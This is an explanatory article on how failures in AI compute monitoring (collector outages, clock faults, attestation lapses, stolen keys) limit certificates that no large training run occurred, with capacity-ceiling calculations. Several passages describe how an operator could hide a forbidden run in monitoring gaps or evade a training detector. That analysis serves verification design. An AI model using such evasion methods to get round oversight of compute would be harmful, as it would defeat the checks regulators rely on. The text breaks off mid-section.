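# Failures in AI compute monitoring and what they do to certificates that no training run took place

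## What a no-run certificate claims and what it rests on

A no-run certificate is a statement that no AI training run above a given size took place on a known set of chips during a given period. The idea belongs to research on verification, the study of how a government or company could show others that it is keeping a promise to limit AI development. The term is not standard. The closest match in the literature is a chapter by Scher and Thiergart (2024) on how to verify that known computing hardware is not carrying out a large training run. The chapter appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

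In exact form the claim has four variables:

*No training run performed more than F operations on inventory S between times t₀ and t₁.*

F is a count of floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. In a training run, chips turn data into a model by repeatedly computing the model's output, measuring its error and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, over weeks or months. The run's training compute is the total number of operations it uses. S, the monitored inventory, is a list of accelerator chips. These specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, do this arithmetic in bulk and exchange results over fast links, so thousands of them can work on one model. The certification window runs from t₀ to t₁. The operator (called the "prover" in many papers) runs the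 chips, and the verifier checks the operator's evidence.

Legislators have already picked values for F, though for other purposes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it.

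*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula for total operations, which multiplies peak operations per second per chip by utilization (the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice), active seconds, and the number of chips. At an assumed 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 operations on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly the class of an H100, needs 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. Ten thousand such chips would finish it in 29 days.

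A real certificate would have to settle questions that the one-line form leaves open, including which operations count and where a run begins and ends. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the deployed model, with specific exclusions. They also warn that developers may move to continuous training, in which compute accumulates over long periods with no clear start or finish.

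A certificate can be true even if a run exceeded F in total, because part of the run may have taken place outside S or before t₀. For example, a run that did 60% of its work on S and 40% on chips elsewhere could exceed F overall while staying under F on S. The same is true of a run that started a month before t₀. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND-led working paper. They suggest a buffer, so that if the limit that matters is F, each part of the system is checked against something like half of F.

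### From the chip to the verifier

A certificate would rest on a very large number of small measurements. The chain below combines pieces from existing chips and from proposals, and its numbers are invented. No operator is known to run the full chain for this purpose.

Suppose one chip's energy counter reads 5,210 kilowatt-hours at noon and 5,216 at midnight. The chip used 6 kilowatt-hours in twelve hours, an average of 500 watts, so it was busy.

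The number starts in a sensor on or beside the chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty hardware mechanisms, notes that H100s already carry performance counters for operations, instructions, link traffic, memory accesses and power. Many useful measurements are running totals that only rise until something resets them to zero. If the energy counter resets at nine in the evening and reads 1.5 at midnight, that reading covers only the last three hours, and the verifier can no longer use it to work out the energy used in the nine hours before the reset. Ansari also cautions that Nvidia designed the H100's counters for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they are weak evidence against an operator who wants to cheat.

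The collector comes next. It is the software or separate device that reads the counter at intervals and passes the reading on. If it stops, no readings arrive, which is called a collector outage. The collector or the chip also attaches a time to each reading, so this is the first stage at which a clock fault can cause errors. If the midnight reading is stamped 20:00, the same 6 kilowatt-hours appear to have been used in eight hours, and the calculated average power wrongly rises to 750 watts even though the energy total is correct.

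Anyone could type a number, so the chip or a trusted component next to it signs the reading with a secret key. A separate signed report, the attestation, shows the verifier which device holds that key and what software it has loaded. On the H100, Ansari writes, this relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture and on a startup process that checks the firmware's signature. If attestation lapses, the figure of 5,216 may still be correct, but the verifier no longer has grounds to believe that it came from that chip running approved software. Designs differ on whether signing happens before or after the collector handles the reading. Signing before is safer, because a faulty or dishonest collector then can't alter the number without invalidating the signature.

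The signed reading now travels over a network to an archive. If the link breaks and the sender has kept no copy, the reading is lost, as it would be in a collector outage. Late delivery raises the separate problem of freshness, because the verifier has to be able to tell a new report from an old one replayed. In the archive, a failed disk can destroy readings that were already collected, leaving the same gap as an outage. Clock faults matter again here because the archive orders readings from thousands of chips by their timestamps. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes a proposal for company reporting, with a sketch of an archive whose entries give the chip type, the chip-hours, the user, the model and the kind of work.

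At the end of the chain the verifier checks the signatures, subtracts earlier totals from later ones, and compares the result with what the operator said the chip was doing.

Cloud providers already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for billing, and Ansari rates that layer as deployable today. Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip still needs research and development. Ansari cites one estimate that this would take the leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

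### Why absence is harder to certify than a declared run

Erben and colleagues treat verifying declared runs and searching for undeclared ones as separate problems, and they list largely different methods for each.

A regulator can check a declared training run by comparing two estimates of its compute, which the developer makes from the hardware (chips, hours, utilization) and from the model (parameters and training data). Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. The regulator can add a third estimate from energy consumption, or ask the cloud provider for its own records. According to the study, these checks can fail against a developer who falsifies every figure consistently, but they work well despite ordinary faults. If a day of power readings disappears, the training code, the data, and copies of the model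 saved before and after that day remain as evidence of the run.

An undeclared run has no such file. For these runs, Erben and colleagues turn to customer checks at cloud providers and maps of large computing clusters, using satellite images or energy tracking to find hidden clusters. These methods identify who could have trained a large model, but they don't show what a known chip was doing at a given time.

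*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that a state can demonstrate a capability by using it, but showing that it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of many kinds. The paper also points to the way around this difficulty. Because computing power is finite, the more of it the verifier can attribute to known and permitted work, the less remains for anything else.

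All the serious proposals rely on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier tests the registry, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unverified for a violation to have occurred. Scher and Thiergart call that argument "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying chip activity.

A no-run certificate has to account for every chip in every hour. Ten thousand chips over ninety days make 21.6 million chip-hours, and each needs an entry, even if the entry is "idle" or "switched off". If an hour is missing, the chip could have done any computation within its physical capacity during that time. This is less of a problem in the log of a declared run, where the rest of the job's history helps to fill the gap.

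A training limit above zero makes verification harder still. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, separates the goal of checking that chips do only inference (the use of models that already exist) from the goal of checking that training stays within an agreed limit. Lui considers the second arguably more technically demanding. One reason is that if the rules permit runs below F, the verifier must rule out that twenty permitted small runs were pieces of one large forbidden run.

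### The main proposals

The modern discussion starts with Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). In his design, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions, and the verifier checks that the training it describes would have produced the snapshots. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and governments track chips from the factory so that nobody can accumulate an uncounted stock. Shavit says that his method proves a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. He presented it as a high-level design with open problems, some of which remain open.

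Much later work has adopted Baker and colleagues' framework, which divides verification into two subgoals. Subgoal 1 is to check that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules. Subgoal 2 is to check that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres (2.A) or in hidden ones (2.B). A no-run certificate mainly concerns 2.A, but it also relies on Subgoal 1, because a declared use accounts for chip-time only if the declaration is true.

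The working paper then describes six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers are meant to be largely independent, which helps when monitoring fails, because a lapse in the chips' attestation does not affect a power meter on the rack. But the paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and it says that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

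Scher and Thiergart first exclude hardware that could not support a large training run, then list ways to show that the rest was not used for one: re-running part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, classifying chip activity from outside measurements, or adding secure processors beside the chips. Their most interesting option here is a cap on bandwidth. A pod of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside can answer users' queries but cannot usefully share a large training run with other pods. The verifier then relies less on an unbroken hourly record of each chip's work and more on cameras and inspections to ensure that nobody changes the cables. They caution that advances in training methods could make the limit less effective.

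Most newer papers address only one part of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with raw evidence of compute use in known clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys the whole field but leaves open what should happen after a verifier detects a violation.

### Legal and institutional status in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no law, treaty or company scheme is publicly known to issue a no-run certificate.

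The existing legal instruments closest to a no-run certificate cover training runs that did happen. The EU regime depends on developers reporting their own training compute. A US executive order of 2023 imposed similar reporting duties until another order revoked it in January 2025, and Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. Ansari concluded in April 2026 that none of the three had an independent technical means of checking whether reported figures are accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. There is also little sign of a treaty that would need certificates. In November, Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reported that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

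The technology isn't ready either. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable if implemented today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still judged the tools unready on 1 December in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*. On that account, a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting down data centres.

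So far there is only companies' own word. Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed that it had delayed pre-training a new base model for more than a month over security, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, of at least six weeks, to the next flagship model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued. Such an announcement is less specific than the formal claim: it gives a rough time window but no F and no list of chips, and it comes from the operator alone.

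Some proposals would bring in outsiders. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the companies with employee-like access. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, examines that plan mainly for antitrust risk. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to publish how they divide their compute between research and serving customers, and third-party auditors to check the figures. Dean and Larsen work out that scheme in detail and argue that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6%.

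A 6% error would be good for a disclosure of percentages, but far too large for a no-run certificate at the EU's threshold if it represented unexplained chip-time. Over ninety days, 6% of the time on a million chips is about 130 million chip-hours, about 19 times the 6.9 million that the example run above needed.

### Two working assumptions

The analysis of monitoring failures in the following sections takes two things as given, and neither is secure in practice.

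One assumption is that the inventory, S, contains every chip on which the operator could do large-scale training. A certificate for S can be true even if the operator does the forbidden training in a second data centre that isn't listed. Other researchers make the same simplification. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* excludes undeclared hardware entirely, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that monitors have already located the vast majority of AI chips. Shavit observed in 2023 that sellers had already shipped hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lack the security features his scheme requires. No such system can reliably detect a run small enough to be done entirely on unmonitored chips.

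The other assumption is that the verifier can tell a large training run from permitted work using an intact record, meaning one that is complete, authentic and correctly dated. Scher and Thiergart doubt that many outside measurements allow this, since a state could accept training that is 20% slower if that made it look like inference. Recent experiments are more encouraging. They include *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which used simulated data, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), which used about 23 hours of recordings. If both assumptions hold, the only chip-time in doubt is chip-time without an intact record.

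## Why a break in monitoring limits the claim without showing a run

Suppose the collector for 10,000 chips stops for 24 hours in the middle of a ninety-day certification window. The readings before and after the break look ordinary. The operator says the chips spent the missing day answering users' queries, as they had all week. That may well be true, but the verifier has only the operator's word for how those 240,000 chip-hours were used.

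### Run, no run, undecided

For any period, a verifier can reach one of three verdicts: "run" (a training run took place), "no run" (none took place) or "undecided" (the records are not enough to tell).

A verifier needs positive evidence to conclude "run." In Shavit's scheme, for instance, a stored snapshot of model parameters that fits none of the developer's training transcripts would point to an undeclared run. To conclude "no run," the verifier needs an account of what every chip did in every hour. If it has neither, the verdict is "undecided."

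An integrity failure moves the affected period from "no run" to "undecided" because it removes the hourly account that "no run" depends on. It can't move the period to "run", because a missing power reading is not a high power reading. A gap also doesn't help an operator whom the verifier has already caught. If last week's records show a run past the limit, they still show it after this Tuesday's records are lost.

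The verifier needs "undecided" as a possible verdict. If every gap counted as a pass, an operator could get a certificate by not keeping records. Counting every gap as a violation would make the verifier accuse honest operators all the time, because hardware in large clusters fails often. Erben and colleagues put the rate at roughly one hardware failure every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, or about 4,300 in ninety days. Many of those failures would not affect the monitoring, but an honest operator of that size would still be unlikely to get through a whole window with a perfect record.

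Given the failure rate, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators consider accepting aggregate figures, such as average chip participation, average utilization and total runtime, instead of a log for every chip. That is sensible for a declared run, where the regulator wants to know how big the run was, but it would be a bad rule for a no-run certificate. The chips in doubt are the ones that didn't report, and an average over the rest contains no information about them.

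### What a gap does to the odds

Whether a gap is evidence of a run depends on a comparison. How often would a gap like this occur if the operator were hiding a run, and how often would it occur if the operator were not? Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then says:

*odds of a run after seeing the gap = odds before × likelihood ratio*

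Suppose that 100 of 10,000 certification windows, or 1%, contain a concealed run, and that 5% of windows have a day-long gap in monitoring, whether or not they contain a run. (These frequencies are invented.) Then 5 of the 100 windows with a run have a gap, and so do 495 of the 9,900 windows without one. Of the 500 windows with gaps, 5 contain a run, which is the same 1% as among all windows, so the gap gives the verifier no evidence about whether a run took place.

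If gaps are four times as common when there is a run to hide, 20% of the windows with a run have a gap. The counts become 20 gaps with a run and 495 without, so the probability of a run, given a gap, is 20 in 515, or about 3.9%. That is nearly four times the starting probability of 1%, but it is still about 96% likely that no run took place. A gap would have to be 99 times as likely with a concealed run as without one to raise the probability from 1% to 50%.

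A ratio of four could be too high or too low. Shavit models the operator as a "covert adversary", a party that will break the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such an operator can use gaps to hide forbidden work, which pushes the ratio above one. But a conspicuous gap also invites inspectors, so the same operator has a reason to keep its monitoring in unusually good order and do the forbidden work elsewhere, which could push the ratio below one. No single value fits every failure, and tests for deliberate gaps are attempts to estimate the ratio for a particular failure from its details.

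A gap deprives the verifier of evidence that a complete record would have provided. Suppose a complete record would expose a run 99 times out of 100 and would never raise a false alarm. Of the 100 windows with a run, only one would produce a clean record, as would all 9,900 windows without a run. A complete, clean record therefore lowers the probability of a run from 1% to about 0.01%. If the gap is long enough to hold the whole run, and gaps are equally common with and without a run, the probability stays at 1%. The gap is then no reason to suspect the operator more than before the window began, but it leaves the probability of a run about a hundred times as high as a complete, clean record would have.

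### The capacity ceiling

A verifier can calculate whether a break in monitoring was large enough to hold the whole run. Developers in Europe already do a similar calculation, and they have had official guidance on it since July 2025 in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). For a declared run, the Commission uses the formula from the previous section, which multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilization.

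For a gap, the verifier knows the number of chips, their peak speed and how long the records are missing, but not the utilization. The safe course is to set it to 100%. The result is the capacity ceiling, the most computation that the chips could physically have done while nobody had a trustworthy record of them:

*capacity ceiling = sum over all gaps of (chips × peak operations per second × seconds)*

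During the missing day above, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second could have performed at most 10,000 × 10^15 × 86,400, or about 8.6 × 10^23, operations. If the same outage affected 100,000 chips, the maximum would be about 8.6 × 10^24.

Whether these numbers are large depends on the limit. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the revoked American reporting threshold was 10^26. Some proposals for an international halt would set much lower limits. The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

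| One-day gap on | Capacity ceiling | Share of 10^24 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 8.6 × 10^23 | 86% | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 chips | 8.6 × 10^24 | 860% | 86% | 8.6% |

Suppose the records for the other 89 days are intact and show no training. A forbidden run would then have to fit entirely inside the missing day. On 10,000 chips, such a run would fall far short of 10^25, so the verifier can still certify the whole window at that level, even though it can't tell whether any training took place on the missing day. On 100,000 chips, the verifier could only just certify the window, because another four hours without records would raise the maximum possible compute above 10^25.

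The limits that Scher and colleagues propose leave very little room for monitoring failures. The 100,000-chip gap could hold more than eight runs of the prohibited size. Even 10,000 chips could reach the 10^22 level in about 17 minutes, so a certificate at that level would need records with almost no interruptions.

The margin below the limit is smaller if the intact part of the record contains permitted training. Suppose the operator declared a run of 9.5 × 10^24 operations, which is legal under a limit of 10^25. During the missing day, 10,000 chips could have added 8.6 × 10^23 operations to that run, taking it to nearly 10.4 × 10^24, which is over the limit. The verifier therefore has to add the ceiling on hidden work to any declared training that work could have extended, and compare the total with the limit.

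The ceiling of 8.6 × 10^23 operations does not estimate how much computation the chips did during the gap. If the collector stopped because the building lost power, the chips did no computation that day, but the ceiling stays at 8.6 × 10^23 until someone proves the power cut. A verifier who reports that "up to 8.6 × 10^23 operations" are in doubt is describing how much computation the record could have missed, though a newspaper would probably misreport the figure as 8.6 × 10^23 suspicious operations.

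Assuming 100% utilization is unrealistic. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, which would lower the 100,000-chip ceiling to between 1.7 × 10^24 and 5.2 × 10^24. (At full speed, the example run in the previous section would need 2.8 million chip-hours instead of 6.9 million.) The two sides could agree on a lower figure in advance, which might be reasonable for a treaty. But the ceiling would then depend on an assumption about how well engineers can use their chips, whereas peak speed depends only on the hardware.

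### Why separate gaps go into one sum

A training run can be paused and resumed. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the model part-way through training, and can load one later to continue training. Erben and colleagues describe each checkpoint as building on the one before, with only the new computation added. So a run can stop when monitoring resumes and continue in the next monitoring gap, a week or a month later.

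A verifier who judged gaps one at a time could miss their combined size. A one-day gap on 10,000 chips leaves room for less than 9% of 10^25 FLOP, which a verifier might accept, but twelve such gaps add up to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission already allows developers to add up compute this way for declared runs, calculating each period separately when the number of chips changes during training.

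Gaps at different sites also count toward the total. Scher and Thiergart point out that progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over chips that are far apart, may make even small clusters useful in combination for a large run. Two sites that each lose half a day of records may therefore matter as much as one site that loses a whole day.

The same reasoning applies when combining certificates. If two consecutive quarters each have a total ceiling of 6 × 10^24, the verifier can certify either quarter at 10^25, provided the intact records contain no training. It can't combine them to certify the half-year at 10^25, because a run could have started in the gaps of one quarter and finished in the gaps of the next.

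Adding up all the unobserved chip time overstates how much computation a hidden run could have used. If each of 10,000 chips loses five minutes of records a day, every chip at a different moment, the upper limit over ninety days is 2.7 × 10^23 operations. But it is hard to see how anyone would use that time for a large run, since the chips have to exchange results as they go and only a few dozen are ever unobserved together. A verifier could count only the periods when many connected chips were unobserved at once, but it would then have to defend a claim about which training methods are practical. Scher and Thiergart's warning about distributed training suggests that such a claim could go out of date. The full sum doesn't depend on such a claim, so it seems the better default, with any reduction stated openly.

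### Number formats and starting models

A gap can be more serious than the table suggests for two further reasons. The first is that chips can do more operations per second by working with coarser numbers, which take up fewer bits. The H100's 10^15 operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and Erben and colleagues say that 8-bit formats typically double it.

The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so a ceiling meant for comparison with the EU threshold has to use the fastest format in which someone could have trained a model. Newer chips are much faster at lower precision. Nvidia's published specifications for its Rubin chip work out at 4 × 10^15 operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 for 8-bit numbers, and they list 35 × 10^15 for training in a 4-bit format called NVFP4. On 10,000 of these chips, the ceiling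 for a one-day gap is 3.5 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, 1.5 × 10^25 at 8 bits and 3.0 × 10^25 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the ceiling reaches the EU threshold after eight hours without records.

Until recently, it was doubtful that anyone could train a model with 4-bit numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) presents what it calls the first successful 4-bit training of models with billions of parameters on trillions of tokens (word fragments), with accuracy comparable to 8-bit training. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, then compared several methods on two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, each trained on up to a trillion tokens. With their best method, the final training error was less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for the smaller model and less than 0.81% for the larger.

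Agrusa and colleagues got these results by keeping the last 15% of the network's layers in 16-bit format. When they put every layer of the smaller model into 4-bit format, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. If 15% of the operations have to run at the 16-bit speed, a Rubin chip averages about 16 × 10^15 operations per second instead of 35 × 10^15. The one-day ceiling for 10,000 chips then falls from 3.0 × 10^25 operations to about 1.4 × 10^25, which is still above the EU threshold. A cautious verifier would probably use the higher figure anyway, since a better method could remove the need for the 16-bit layers. Erben and colleagues similarly advise using the peak speed of the smallest format when a chip runs several jobs in different formats at once, and accepting that this may overstate the total.

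The alternative is to write the certificate in terms of 16-bit operations and convert everything else. The parties would then have to agree how many 4-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation, and they would have reasons to reopen the question as training results kept improving.

An operator may also use the unobserved time to improve an existing model rather than train one from scratch. For the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, the European Commission counts the computation used to train the existing model towards the new model's total. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24 operations. A one-day gap on 100,000 chips of the older kind allows another 8.6 × 10^24. That is below the threshold on its own, but the combined total of about 1.36 × 10^25 exceeds it.

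The certificate would still be true, as it would for a run that began before the window. But someone who read it as a promise that no model above 10^25 had come out of the data centre would be wrong. To support that broader promise, a certificate would have to set its limit much lower, or subtract from it the compute used to train the largest model the operator could have started from.

European law also has a relative test for changes to existing models, though for another purpose. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For gpt-oss-120B, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24. The gap on 100,000 chips allows about five times that much compute, and the gap on 10,000 chips allows about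 half.

### How far a good detector helps

The argument so far assumes that the verifier can recognise training in an intact record. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most direct test of this assumption using ordinary chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor (GPU, the usual kind of AI chip), from a laptop card to the large B200 that data centres use. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, including scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

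Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters that Nvidia already builds into its GPUs once a second. The counters cover how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip and reveals nothing about the content of the model or the data. Rahman and Tajdari then built a classifier that labels each 30-second stretch of readings as training or not. It is a random forest, which here takes a vote among 400 simple decision trees.

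The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen. It recognised 98.9% of the training stretches (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others (its false-positive rate). A physical reason to expect good results is that adjusting the parameters means working backwards through the model's calculation, which takes about twice as much computation as running it forwards. Rahman and Tajdari infer that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

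These are strong results, but they don't carry over directly to a certificate. Each label covers only half a minute. A chip running only inference produces 2,880 such stretches a day, and at a false-positive rate of 3.1%, about 90 of them would raise a false alarm. The proportion of alarms that are false also depends on how common training is. In the study, 62% of the runs were training. In a data centre where training made up only 1% of the stretches, about three out of four alarms from the same classifier would be false. A verifier would have to combine results from many stretches and many chips before concluding anything. That should help a lot, but less than if the errors were independent, because a job that is misclassified once will probably be misclassified again.

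The experiments were also small, using about 117 GPU-hours in total and no more than eight GPUs in any one test. The headline figures don't hold for every kind of disguise. In the hardest cases, the people disguising the training had studied how the classifier worked, and it detected between 43% and 87% of the types that were new to it.

All of these figures depend on three hardware guarantees, which Rahman and Tajdari set out. The monitoring software must read the counters from a source that the operator can't tamper with. Each reading sent to the verifier must be signed with a key held in the hardware, with protection against anyone replaying old readings. The monitoring software must also prove at startup that nobody has replaced it with a version that labels everything as inference. The experiments tested none of these guarantees and measured only how well a classifier performs on readings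 assumed to be genuine.

The accuracy figures also assume that there are readings. They cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, because the other eight produced fewer than five readings each. Leaving out such runs is normal in an experiment, but a verifier can't leave out a chip whose readings are missing, because the certificate covers that chip too.

Detector accuracy and record integrity are therefore separate quantities, and a certificate has to state both. The missing day at the start of this section removes 240,000 of 21.6 million chip-hours, leaving the record 98.9% complete, which by coincidence is also the classifier's recall. When the classifier misses 1.1% of the training stretches, other stretches from the same run will usually reveal the run. The missing 1.1% of the record is a single block covering every chip, so the classifier has no data from that day to classify. Multiplying the two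 figures to get a 97.8% chance of catching a run would also be a mistake, because an operator who knows that the collector is down can choose to train then. Even with a perfect classifier, the ceiling for that day would still be 8.6 × 10^23 operations.

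## Attestation lapses

The training detector that Rahman and Tajdari tested needs readings from a genuine chip running approved monitoring software, and attestation is the usual way to verify both the chip and the software.

### One attestation, step by step

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general procedure for remote attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an Internet Engineering Task Force document. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a "relying party" acts on the result. For a no-run certificate, the device would be an AI chip or its host server, and the relying party would be whoever reads the certificate.

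Nvidia already sells chips that can do this. It designed the system for customers who rent chips in someone else's data centre and don't want the owner to see their data. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together from driver code, patents and experiments on an H100. The checking program in their account runs on the server in a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment whose memory the processor encrypts. One check goes roughly as follows:

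1. The verifier picks an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip assembles its measurements. A measurement here is a hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software or a setting, which changes if anyone alters the original. The H100's report has room for 64 of them, plus information that identifies the driver and firmware versions.
3. The chip signs the report, including the nonce, with its attestation key. It derives this key at startup from a secret that Nvidia fused into the silicon and from measurements of its early firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key.
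4. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a real Nvidia chip by following a chain of five certificates, from Nvidia's root certificate down to the one for the attestation key. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a tampered driver could supply a false one. It also asks an Nvidia online service whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate in the chain.
5. The verifier downloads signed reference files from another Nvidia service. These list the hashes that Nvidia expects for each version of the driver and firmware, and the verifier compares them with the chip's measurements.
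6. If everything matches, the chip passes, and the user can let it start protected work.

Gu and colleagues' verifier uses a slightly different order, checking the certificates before it asks for the report. Customers can also leave the checking to Nvidia, whose *Architecture Overview* describes a cloud service that receives the evidence, fetches the reference file and returns a signed result.

A passed attestation check only gives the verifier a reason to believe readings from other sources, because the attestation report contains no count of operations and no list of jobs. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) add in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's comparable system for processors, that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the approved monitoring program has a bug that drops every tenth reading, the chip will still pass every check.

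### What the verifier loses in each kind of lapse

Any of these steps can fail, and the amount of chip-time in doubt varies enormously with the cause.

| Lapse | What the verifier lacks | Chip-time in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed or late response | A report for that check | From the last good report to the next one |
| Unreachable service | A verdict on a report that it may already hold | The same, unless it can finish the check later |
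| Expired certificate | A current endorsement of the key or reference file | From the expiry date until renewal |
| Firmware mismatch | Software that it recognises | From the last matching report to the next one |
| Revoked certificate | The manufacturer's backing | Depends on when and why the manufacturer withdrew it |
| Compromised signing key | A reason to believe signatures made with that key | Everything signed since the compromise |

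*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes Targon, a marketplace on which strangers rent out servers with AI chips. Manifold Labs, which runs Targon, wrote the paper with Intel. Each server attests at startup and again about every 72 minutes. Suppose a server passes at 12:00, misses the check at 13:12 and passes again at 14:24. Its activity is in doubt for the 144 minutes between the two passes. Even if all 10,000 chips in a cluster missed the same check, the capacity ceiling for that interval would be 8.6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold.

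As soon as a server fails a check, Targon marks it as offline and stops sending it work. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect certain memory attacks remotely. It similarly treats a missing response as a strong sign of "compromise or malfunction". It adds no defence against a hacked machine staying silent, because the machine would only cut itself off from the others.

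Treating a machine that misses an attestation check as offline makes sense when its owner or an attacker wants something from the network, such as rent or data. But an operator hiding a training run would not mind its chips being marked offline while they kept computing. It wants only the certificate from the verifier, so the certificate has to count the missed check as unobserved chip-time.

An unreachable service can interrupt the checks on every chip at once. Intel's attestation service forwards evidence about Nvidia chips to Nvidia's service. Intel warns that if Nvidia's service is slow or down, its own will return an error, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. An operator could also lose access by mismanaging an account, because Nvidia announced that its attestation services would require an API key (a password for software) from 15 August 2025. In these cases the chip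 may still have responded properly, so a verifier that kept the signed report and its own record of when it sent the nonce and received the response could in principle finish the check once service was restored.

Expiry is usually the least worrying lapse. It doesn't mean that anyone has stolen a key, and signatures made before the expiry date remain as trustworthy as they were.

A firmware mismatch is harder to interpret, because a real chip has validly signed a list of software that the verifier doesn't recognise. Nvidia's attestation library has separate error codes for a wrong nonce, an invalid signature, a firmware mismatch and a reference file of the wrong version. A verifier should distinguish them too. A wrong reference file may only mean that the verifier compared an updated driver with out-of-date hashes. If no reference file matches, the verifier doesn't know what software produced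 the readings since the last good report and can't use them, however ordinary they look.

Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists two neighbouring errors that are easy to confuse. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the chip's certificate chain, the advice is to stop using the device or software and get a replacement. If the signatures in the chain fail verification, a file may be missing, and reinstalling the attestation software may fix the error.

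A revocation's effect on earlier reports depends on the reason for it, which is one of the fields that Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists for the certificates behind its reference files. If Nvidia revoked a certificate because a newer one had replaced it, earlier reports should be unaffected. If Nvidia revoked it because someone had stolen the key, some of those reports may be forgeries.

### When someone steals the key

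Someone who steals a chip's attestation key can sign a report that lists any software. The signature, certificates and hashes will all pass verification, so the verifier sees no failure at the time and may learn of the theft months later.

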